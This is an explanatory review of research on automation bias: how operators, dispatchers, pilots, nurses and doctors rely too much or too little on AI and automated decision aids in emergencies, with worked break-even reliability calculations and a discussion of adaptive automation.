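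Researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5 at three points in each scenario, rather than timing them as is usual with SPAM. Participants without advice had to say which alarm to check first and why, then explain the cause of an alarm and what they intended to do. The advice group's versions of these two questions asked what the system was suggesting and whether the suggestion was clear. Lower scores on these versions could reflect their wording or earlier timing. The researchers also knew which group they were scoring.

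The final question, which was the same for everyone, asked participants after they had acted what they expected to change in the plant, and why. The advice group scored significantly lower here too, judging by the order in which the papers list the questions and the scores. This is the experiment's best evidence for a real loss of awareness, since different wording cannot explain the difference in scores. Scores on the middle question, about planning, did not differ significantly (p = 0.14).

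Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest over-reliance as a cause. They argue that people who work through a procedure take longer but understand the situation better. This is plausible and fits the finding by Abbas and colleagues that the advice group opened fewer of the detailed plant screens. But depending on advice is over-reliance only if the advice is not reliable enough to justify it, and here the system had been given the faults in advance. The experiment shows that people understood less when they had advice, but it does not show that they trusted the advice too much.

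Within the advice group, people who acknowledged more of the suggestions had higher SPAM scores, and so did those who followed the recommended settings more closely. But two of the three questions for this group were about the suggestions, so anyone who read them carefully was bound to do better. These results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that relying on the system lowers awareness.

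Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased with advice, but in their results and discussion they report that it fell. The fall is probably the correct finding, because it agrees with the tests by Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the system when operators have too little time for the normal procedures, and encouraging them to use the procedures otherwise. This would preserve operators' understanding in slow events. It depends on operators being able to tell early how much time they have, which is difficult when a tank's pressure has just begun to fall.

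### When participants ignored the advice

Many participants with access to the advice barely used it. Amazu and colleagues saw many rely instead on the on-screen procedures, which were more familiar. Some turned to the suggestions only when they realised they had no time to read a full procedure. Several did not notice the suggestions immediately, and others skipped important steps in them.

Using both the suggestion box and the procedures could be worse than using one. The box gave shortened versions of steps that were also in the procedures, and participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted. According to Amazu and colleagues, this confusion harmed their performance and trust, and they stopped using the advice.

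The averages for the advice group combine people who followed the suggestions with people who ignored them, so the time saved and the loss of awareness could both be larger among those who used the advice than the figures show. Comparing users with non-users would not reliably measure these effects, because the people who chose to follow the advice may have been more capable or more confident to begin with.

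Abbas and colleagues compared two participants, one who relied on the procedures and one who used the advice and its exact settings. The first reacted and recovered more slowly, faced more alarms and opened more screens. The second also seemed more aware of the situation. A comparison of two people cannot show whether the advice caused these differences.

Amazu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how much the procedures helped, and found no significant difference in any scenario between people who had on-screen procedures alone and those who also had AI advice. In the temperature scenario, the average ratings were 3.3 and 3.1. All four groups in the larger study gave their lowest ratings in this scenario. Its difficulty is therefore a more likely explanation for the decline in the advice group's ratings than growing reliance on the AI, which Amazu and colleagues suggest as a reason.

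Participants also ignored human advice. In the temperature scenario, the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them concentrated on it alone. A flashing, audible alarm is hard to ignore, no matter who says it can wait.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Some of the evidence comes from real emergency calls. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what a frightened caller says and tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Every minute of delay reduces the chance of survival.

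*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software alerts help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. Speech recognition converted emergency calls in Copenhagen to text, and a model looked for signs of cardiac arrest. When the model suspected one, the call was randomly assigned to show the dispatcher an alert or not. The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019, and the model flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 calls.

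| | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Calls flagged by the model | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The 2.6-percentage-point difference was not significant (p = 0.15). A rough calculation from these numbers gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +7 points, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

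The result was disappointing given that, across all calls, the model identified 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5%. But an alert could help only in calls that the model had flagged, and in those calls dispatchers without alerts missed only 32 of 336 arrests (about 10%). The arrests that the model detected were probably also easier for dispatchers to recognise, so the alerts could add little.

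False alerts may also have played a part. Only 654 of the flagged calls, about one in eight, were confirmed cardiac arrests. A dispatcher who has seen several false alerts in a row has some reason to discount the next one, although sending help to a false alarm does much less harm than missing an arrest.

An aid can thus outperform people when tested alone and still do little to improve their performance when they use it. To predict the benefit, a dispatch centre would need to know how many arrests the model catches that its dispatchers miss and how often an alert would change their minds, neither of which can be worked out from the model's overall accuracy.

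The software based its alerts on the call, regardless of the dispatcher's workload, so the trial does not show whether alerts would be more useful at busy times.

### Less use of automation in complex events

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, examines how dispatchers worked with a system that automatically assigns ambulances to medical emergencies according to the characteristics of the event. It found that the more complex the event, the more likely dispatchers were to choose an ambulance themselves instead of using the system, although designers often justify decision support by the help it can give in difficult cases.

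This resembles the Halden observations, in which nuclear operators liked automation in routine sequences but took back control in critical ones. It differs from the formaldehyde plant results, where some participants turned to the advice because they were short of time. Complexity may therefore reduce reliance by giving operators reasons to doubt the software, while time pressure may increase it by making it harder to work without the software. In an emergency with both, it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

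Dispatchers who avoid the system in complex events are under-relying on it only if its choices would have been better than theirs. If the software lacks data showing that a road is closed or that two calls concern the same accident, the dispatcher is right to override it. If it has the relevant data and calculates travel times more accurately than the dispatcher, overriding it could delay an ambulance. A higher rate of manual choices could occur in either case.

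Dispatchers use information that is hard to give to a computer. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes how specialists decide when to send advanced medical teams. It reports that they use several systems in very different ways and that their decisions change when all the teams are busy. They also need to know who is describing the scene, since a paramedic's account means something different from a bystander's. Before accepting a suggestion, they would want to see the intermediate steps they would have gone through themselves.

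Selective use also makes the benefits of an aid hard to measure. In an invented example, a centre handles 1,000 simple events and 200 complex ones. Dispatchers use the aid in 90% of the simple events and 40% of the complex ones. With or without the aid, they send the right ambulance in 95% of simple events and 70% of complex ones.

| | Simple events | Complex events | Right ambulance sent |
|---|---|---|---|
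| Aid used | 900 | 80 | 93% |
| Aid not used | 100 | 120 | 81% |

The centre's records would show a 12-point advantage for an aid that does nothing, because dispatchers use it mostly for simple events. Comparing simple events with simple events, and complex with complex, would remove the error in this example. In practice, dispatchers notice difficulties that the records omit, so some of the bias would remain. The Copenhagen trial avoided it by randomly selecting which calls received an alert.

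## Why operators follow wrong advice

Sending an ambulance after a false alert usually does little harm, but in a cockpit or a control room, wrong advice can lead an operator to shut down working equipment and leave the faulty equipment running. In the early 1990s, psychologists began using flight simulators to test how often people make such errors.

### Early experiments with pilots, students and a robot

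In a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, an engine caught fire on a simulated flight, and an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the other engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed this advice although cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same error.

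In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" readings that they had expected but that had never appeared. After an incident, an operator's own account of having checked the instruments is therefore weak evidence that they did so.

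People might miss some events even without automation. To find out how many, Skitka had 80 students complete eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each (*Automation*, a final report to NASA). The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map and watched four gauges. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

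| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" follows from the other figures in the column. The aid raised the total score by five points, but students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by checking an instrument they knew to be accurate.

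Mistakes in this task had no consequences. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) used artificial smoke and fire alarms to make the danger seem more real. Participants first saw a robot guide people in a calm setting. All 26 then followed it in the staged emergency, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

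The evacuation study resembles a real emergency more closely than the student flights, but its results are harder to interpret. Participants may have suspected that the fire was staged and followed the robot because it was also part of the experiment. They were also members of the public in an unfamiliar situation, while a plant operator knows the plant and can check other instruments.

### Five explanations

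Researchers have proposed several reasons for these errors, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Saving effort | People use the aid more when the task or the checking is hard |
| Attention moves away from raw data | People miss what the aid does not mention, and the errors disappear when they see both sources equally clearly |
| Learned reliability | People's use of the aid follows its record, including the kind of error it tends to make |
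| Deference to authority | People follow the aid even after seeing evidence against it |
| Shared responsibility | People check less when they feel that the machine or a colleague is responsible |

Skitka tested whether people don't look at the instruments or look but discount them. Seventy students imagined flying a damaged aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story. Each version stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

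The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. In a similar story about an overheating car, 69 other students also showed no preference on average. Skitka concluded that participants in the flight experiments had followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the instruments, rather than because they had rejected the readings.

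This supports the attention explanation, but the test left out most of what makes an emergency difficult. The students had no other tasks, and the experimenters told them exactly how often each source was right, which no operator knows when a fault is new.

The evidence that operators follow aids to save effort is mixed. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sought an aid's help more and were more influenced by it when the task was difficult, as this explanation predicts. But Skitka's students did not find the flights easier with the aid, and they did not track the target with the joystick any better, as they might have if the aid had saved them effort.

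What operators have learned about an aid's reliability explains some behaviour that a general tendency to trust machines does not. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss dangers or to raise false alarms. The experimenters made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, because earlier differences might have arisen only because false alarms are easier to notice than missed dangers.

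Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount, but they affected behaviour differently. Participants acted on more of the alerts when the aid tended to miss dangers. When it tended to raise false alarms, they were more willing to do nothing while it was silent. Both responses are sensible, because an alert is more believable when false alarms are rare, and silence is more reassuring when missed dangers are rare.

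Each response also makes people more vulnerable to the aid's rarer type of error. People who have learned that every alert is real may act on a false alarm, while those who have learned that no alert means no danger may overlook a danger the aid misses. The task had little of the pressure of an emergency, but the result fits the suggestion that false alerts led Copenhagen dispatchers to discount correct ones.

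People can also follow an aid that they know to be imperfect. Skitka's students estimated that their aid was right about 82% of the time, when by the same measure it was right about 94% of the time. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). This means that students who considered the aid more reliable tended to make more errors, although Skitka interprets the correlation as showing that they made fewer. The students' estimates may also have resulted from their behaviour, since people who checked the gauges would both notice more wrong instructions and avoid following them.

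Commission errors were linked even more strongly with responsibility. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more wrong instructions (r = 0.66). It is less clear whether a sense of responsibility prevents errors. In the 1998 pilot study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful by nature.

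Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. The second student in each pair had to solve arithmetic problems as well as monitor the flight, much as a colleague in a control room would have other work.

Concern about professional responsibility, or an order from a superior, can also lead people in an organisation to follow a system's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was listening to an ambulance report on an elderly woman when an automatic sepsis warning appeared. The warning prompted the charge nurse to tell Hart to take the patient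 to a room immediately. Hart therefore received the advice as an instruction from a senior colleague, which is harder to question than a warning on a screen.

### Weak and strong automation bias

The authority explanation requires cases in which people follow advice despite knowing the evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. Weak automation bias is following a cue, or the absence of one, without checking available evidence that contradicts it. An operator who switches to the backup nitrogen supply on the computer's advice without looking at the flow gauge shows the weak form. If the operator sees that the gauge shows normal flow but switches anyway, assuming the computer is more likely to be right, that is the strong form.

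An experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017) clearly illustrates the weak form. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with simulated software. In simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no software. The researchers partly attributed the commission errors to students looking up less of the information that could have shown that the advice was wrong.

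Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times, about 7% of all assisted estimates.

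Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, however confident the person feels. They are replying to the objection that experts who doubt their own estimate may be right to defer to a tool that has usually been accurate, and are biased only if they follow advice they are confident is wrong, which may hardly ever happen. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system has data on too few people with irregular incomes, but still accepts its rating of such an applicant because it has usually been accurate. Deferring is a mistake here even if the officer has little confidence in their own judgement.

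The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who knows of a specific weakness in the system, but less convincing for the pathologists. If a tool is right in 80% of the cases where it disagrees with an expert, an expert who always follows it will be wrong in one in five of those cases without having reasoned badly. A wrong outcome therefore does not prove excessive trust, and researchers need to know whether deferring helps or hurts on balance. In Rosbach's study, deferring hurt 38 times and helped 29 times, a difference that chance could easily explain.

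In a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), players judged from a partner's past choices whether the partner would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated after advice they believed came from an AI. The same kind of advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. Since these players had already judged the evidence, inattention cannot explain the change. But the game lacked the urgency of an emergency, and an experienced operator may know an aid's limits better than the players did.

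The American Patriot missile crews that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 had already noticed that some of their displays were wrong.

An operator may follow wrong advice without looking at a reading that contradicts it, or may see the reading and believe the computer instead. These cases need different remedies, because making the reading easier to see may help in the first case but not in the second.

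Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the operator could realistically have found and understood the contrary evidence. This excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload. During an alarm flood, for example, the decisive reading may be on a screen that nobody has time to open. An operator who follows wrong advice then is not biased in this sense, and the sensible response would be to reduce the workload or improve the aid.

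### Nurses judging which patients were in danger

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the largest of these experiments, by the university's Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods. In a simulation of remote patient monitoring, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

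Every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked under four conditions:

- with no AI
- with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- with AI annotations that marked the relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

The researchers chose cases on which the algorithm did well, moderately or badly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the three researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The university's summary gives the improvement as 50% to 60% and the decline as more than 100%.

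A loss of more than 100% is possible because the score measures how well participants told emergencies from other cases. In an invented example, participants without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and stable patients a 4, a difference of 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the difference to 4.8. A loss of 100% would reduce it to zero, so the ratings would no longer separate the two groups. A loss of 120% would make it −0.6, meaning that participants worried more about the stable patients than about the emergency patients.

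According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, and its bad predictions led participants to get those cases wrong. The nurses and the algorithm had complementary strengths in principle, but to benefit from them, participants had to recognise which predictions were wrong, and they did not do so reliably.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone pushed judgements in the same directions, but less strongly. Highlighting important readings is therefore safer than giving a prediction, but highlighting the wrong ones can still mislead.

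Morey and colleagues argue that the AI changed how participants thought, and that neither lack of effort nor a conscious decision to defer to it explains the results. This is possible, and the contrary data were on the same display as the prediction. But a concern rating does not show how long someone looked at the data or how hard they thought, so the ratings alone cannot rule out that participants made less effort. They also cannot distinguish participants who overlooked the vital signs from those who saw them and believed the red bar.

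The task resembles one part of emergency work, deciding which of several patients, calls or alarms needs attention first, but participants rated old cases instead of treating patients. A nurse on a ward could examine the patient or order another test, which might expose a bad prediction before it caused harm. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether professionals resist misleading predictions better. According to the article, years of experience did not reliably predict who could recover from an AI's mistakes across the research group's studies.

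In a different task, explanations made little difference to performance with an aid that was usually right. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked 128 people online to find the one ship among six that was hunting or shadowing their own. Participants moved their ship, watched how the others responded and decided when they had seen enough. This is closer to diagnosing a developing fault than rating a finished case is, because the evidence arrives gradually and depends on what the participant does.

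In earlier experiments without an aid, people were right only about half the time. An aid that highlighted the most likely ship made participants faster and more accurate, but they still did worse than they could have, partly because they did not always follow it. Half of the participants also saw a written reason for each highlight, which had little effect. Patton and colleagues suggest that people may not attend to explanations when a task already takes up most of their attention, which would be a particular problem in an emergency.

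### Doctors and language models

Doctors who use language models show both over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews trials of AI advice in medicine and finds only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74% (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access must have missed much of the help it could have given.

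In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI. Sánchez considers this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single study. Together, the two trials suggest that doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad. If they were wary of all advice, the wrong advice would not have misled them, and if they trusted all of it, they would have scored higher in the GPT-4 trial.

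Written cases are a poor substitute for an emergency because the patient does not get worse while the doctor reads, and the text usually contains all the relevant facts. Current AI models are also much stronger than GPT-4. Stronger models give wrong advice less often, but doctors then get less practice in spotting it.

### Workload, time pressure and expertise

People can follow wrong advice even when they are not overloaded, although overload may well make them do so more often. Researchers long regarded automation bias mainly as a problem of multitasking, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks too, such as reading heart traces and looking for cancer in scans. The prescribing errors described above also appeared in simple cases.

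Unexpectedly, time pressure did not make the pathologists in Rosbach's study replace a correct estimate with a wrong recommendation more often, but when they did, their estimates were further off. A study that counted only how often experts follow wrong advice would have missed this. Estimating tumour cells also has no clear equivalent to opening the wrong valve, a single error that may be enough to cause an accident.

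Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the others but still got most of those cases wrong. Part of each drop in accuracy may come from losing a useful suggestion, because the comparison is between wrong and right advice, not between wrong advice and none. In aviation, by contrast, the 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. Radiologists may use their knowledge to recognise a wrong suggestion, while pilots with thousands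 of uneventful hours may have learned that no alert means all is well.

People sometimes ignore an aid, so it neither misleads nor helps them. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were mostly reliable, although some earlier driving studies had found that people use warnings more when they are more reliable.

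### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Following wrong advice now and then may be an acceptable price for following good advice the rest of the time. Suppose that right advice improves performance by G, wrong advice reduces it by L, and the advice is right with probability p. The average effect is

pG − (1 − p)L.

The aid helps on average when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives pG > L − pL, then p(G + L) > L, and finally

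p > L / (G + L).

If wrong advice does as much harm as right advice does good, the aid has to be right more than half the time to help on balance. If wrong advice does four times as much harm, the aid has to be right more than 80% of the time.

The table applies this to the nursing study. The top row combines the largest gain with the smallest loss, the bottom row combines the smallest gain with the largest loss, and the middle row uses the midpoints.

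| Gain from right predictions | Loss from wrong predictions | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 96% | 59% |
| 60% | 108% | 64% |
| 53% | 120% | 69% |

An aid like this would therefore have to be right about 60% to 70% of the time. These figures come from the most accurate and most misleading predictions, so they apply to an aid that is always clearly right or clearly wrong. A real system also gives middling predictions, such as a 45% risk for a stable patient, which may do less good or harm.

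In Skitka's student flights, the aid increased correct responses by about 11.2 over the 88 events it handled correctly, or 0.13 per event, and reduced them by about 6.2 over the 12 it got wrong, or 0.52 per event. The break-even reliability is 0.52 / (0.13 + 0.52), or about 80%. The aid was right on 88% of events, so it raised the total score. If the gain and loss per event had stayed the same, an aid that was right on only 75% would have lowered it. The threshold is higher than for the nurses because the students already did well without help, which left little to gain.

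Passing the break-even point does not make an aid safe. Suppose that a control room handles 1,000 events, of which 990 are routine and ten are rare and dangerous. The aid is right on every routine event and wrong on every rare one, so it is right 99% of the time. With the midpoint figures from the nursing study, the average effect is

0.99 × 60% − 0.01 × 108% ≈ +58%.

The aid would look excellent in a test that reported only this average. But in the ten dangerous events, operators would do worse than with no aid and would tend to treat the dangerous situation as the safe one. This pattern is plausible because designers have many examples of routine faults to learn from and few of rare ones.

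The average also gives every error the same weight. Suppose that right advice saves $2,000 of lost production, while wrong advice leads to a tank explosion that costs $1 million. To save more than it loses, the aid has to be right more than 1,000,000 / 1,002,000, or 99.8%, of the time. If operators catch nine out of ten wrong recommendations in time, the expected loss from each falls to $100,000 and the threshold to about 98%. Operators' checks can therefore matter as much as the software's accuracy.

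The formula also assumes that L stays the same as the aid improves, but L will change if people learn from the aid's record. Suppose that operators catch half the errors of an aid that is right 80% of the time, but only one in ten errors of an aid that is right 99% of the time. The share of recommendations that are wrong and uncaught falls from 20% × 0.5 = 10% to 1% × 0.9 = 0.9%, so the better aid is much safer overall. But each of its errors is almost twice as likely to get past the operator. A company that measured L with an early, unreliable version would therefore underestimate the damage from each error the improved version makes.

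## Whether adaptation reduces over-reliance or adds to it

Supporters of adaptive automation hope that regular periods of manual work will keep operators checking even a reliable aid. But such automation could make operators more dependent on it by giving them extra help at the hardest moments.

### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known evidence that adaptation helps comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, participants performed a tracking task and managed fuel while software monitored the engines. The software missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

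In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. People in a second group took it over only if they had caught too few malfunctions by then. In a control group, the software did the monitoring throughout. All three groups performed poorly for the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more of the failures, even though the software was doing the monitoring again.

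*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report (Morrison, 1993), describes a test of this design with 18 non-pilots. They caught about 35% of the failures before the change. In the first ten minutes after it, the adaptive groups caught about 60% and the control group about 30%, but the gap narrowed over the rest of the experiment. In a related test, people who monitored the engines entirely by hand caught over 75%, so the manual period only partly reversed the drop in detection caused by automation.

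Experienced pilots also benefited from a manual period, although their detection had fallen less under automation. In one comparison, eight pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions under manual control and 55% with automation. In another test, non-pilots had a second manual period half an hour after the first, and their detection stayed above its original level.

These results support varying the degree of automation, but they provide little evidence about adapting it to the individual. The first group changed over on a fixed schedule and improved about as much as the second. The second group's threshold was 57%, and average detection was about 35%, so most of its members probably fell below the threshold and got the same ten minutes. A plant might therefore get the same benefit from a fixed schedule, without sensors.

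In another experiment in Morrison's report, however, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. The participant chose when to switch in some sessions, and the computer did in others. Early results showed that participants performed worse when there were more switches. Manual periods therefore have to come often enough to keep people watching but not so often that they disrupt the work.

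### Giving work back at the right time

A follow-up study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Brian Hilburn, published in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998), combined extra help with manual periods. Twenty-four pilots flew a one-hour simulation with difficult tracking in the first and last 20 minutes and easier tracking in between, roughly like take-off, cruise and landing.

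One group of eight got help with the tracking in the two difficult phases and took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the easy phase. A second group got the same kinds of change, but with help when the work was easy and extra work when it was hard. A third group had no changes. The first group detected significantly more automation failures than the other two (p < 0.001), performed better on every task and reported less workload. The second group did no better overall than the third.

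Timing seems to matter a great deal, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from manual practice. In the last phase, the first group also had easier tracking than the others, which left more attention for the engines. A group with the manual period but no help with tracking would have separated the two effects. The experimenters also knew in advance when the work would be hard. An adaptive system in a control room has to recognise this as it happens, using the imperfect triggers described earlier.

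In their review for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins tentatively conclude that adaptive automation helps operators recognise automation failures and recover from them. They found only one study that specifically tested this, the 1996 experiment. That study measured whether people noticed a failure, so it provides little evidence about recovery, which in a plant would include finding the cause and restoring control. O'Hara and Higgins also warn that most research on adaptive automation used students and very simple simulations, and that gradual deterioration of automation may be harder to detect than outright failure.

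These experiments tested omission errors, because participants had to catch malfunctions that the software had missed. They did not test whether practice helps people reject a wrong recommendation from a decision support system. It might, because a person who has recently diagnosed faults by hand knows which gauges to look at. But an operator could also become better at noticing malfunctions that the software misses and still accept a wrong diagnosis that it presents with high confidence.

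### Better routine performance, worse failures

Varying the degree of automation matters because high and low degrees have different strengths. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload when it worked. When it failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the bigger they are, the harder they fall.

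O'Hara and Higgins explain how this could happen. Automation improves routine work by freeing the operator to attend to other things, but the operator then pays less attention to the automated task and is slower to notice when it goes wrong. The operator then has to work out what is happening and take over at the same time, so workload jumps from low to very high.

A 2001 study by Lorenz and colleagues, described in the review, illustrates the trade-off with a fault-management aid. At the lowest level the aid guided students in finding faults. At the middle level it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and at the highest it carried them out unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In the 10% of trials where the aid gave no support, performance suffered more at the two higher levels than at the lowest, partly because students looked for information differently depending on how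 much the aid did.

Reducing the degree of automation may not protect operators against wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues (2008) compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out after approval. When the advice was wrong, students followed it about half the time, at roughly the same rate with all three aids. If operators behave the same way, they would be no more likely to catch a wrong diagnosis when an adaptive aid drops its recommendation and shows only its diagnosis.

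The trade-off itself is also disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off's predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and found no such trade-off. In a response to David Kaber, they also argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If so, results from desktop simulations may not carry over to a power station.

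Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the simulation and its measures were unsuitable for testing the effect. Neither side has a decisive case, because the 18 experiments included little evidence from real operators in complex settings, while studies with expert crews tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. The trade-off is a reasonable warning for designers, but nobody can yet say how large it is for experienced operators.

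### Why adaptation might increase over-reliance

An adaptive aid usually gives the most help when the operator's workload is highest. Its advice may also be least reliable then, because unusual faults produce both heavy workloads and misleading readings. The table shows invented scores for how well operators handle an event with two levels of help.

| Level of help | Score when the aid is right | Score when the aid is wrong |
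|---|---|---|
| Relevant readings only | 80 | 60 |
| Full recommendation | 90 | 30 |

If the aid is wrong with probability q, moving from the lower to the higher level changes the average score by

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q.

The higher level of support, a full recommendation, is better as long as the aid's error rate, q, is below 25%. If the aid is wrong in 1% of routine events and 30% of emergencies, the full recommendation raises the average score by 9.6 points in routine events but lowers it by 2 points in emergencies. An aid that gave full recommendations only in emergencies would then be using them only where they lower the average score.

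This result depends on how much operators gain from correct advice in an emergency. If they gain 20 points instead of 10, because they could barely cope alone, the effect becomes 20 − 50q, which is an improvement of 5 points at q = 30%. A designer therefore needs to know both the aid's error rate and the benefit of correct advice in emergencies.

Operators can also over-rely on an adaptive aid if they do not notice that its level of help has changed. Suppose an aid normally reports 95% of small leaks but only 70% when it is hiding minor alarms. If 90% of leaks occur in the normal mode, the aid reports 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5% of them overall. An operator who judges the aid by this overall rate will be too confident that there is no leak when it reports none during an alarm flood, because the rate has then fallen to 70%.

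People may also trust advice more because it seems personal. If an aid changes its wording when an operator is tired, the operator may assume that it is also good at assessing the emergency, although detecting tiredness is unrelated to diagnosing a fault in a tank. Neither the flight experiments above nor the formaldehyde-plant study tested this. A test could give two groups identical advice, some of it wrong, and tell only one group that the system had adjusted the advice to their condition. If that group followed more of the wrong advice, the belief that the advice was adapted would be contributing to over-reliance.

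### When over-reliance looks like mastery

An adaptive aid that monitors operators may also misclassify over-reliance as competence. In the formaldehyde-plant study, Abbas and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more reacted faster and had a lower pulse and lower skin conductance. They take this to mean that people who trust the system are more relaxed. An expert who has correctly understood the fault could produce the same signals.

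The correlations are uncertain. About 25 people used the AI, and Abbas and colleagues focused on correlations stronger than 0.4. In a sample that size, a correlation of 0.4 has a p-value of about 0.05. Thirty unrelated variables would form 435 pairs, and about 22 of these would reach that level by chance. Participants also rated their trust after all three scenarios, so runs that went well may have raised their trust in the system.

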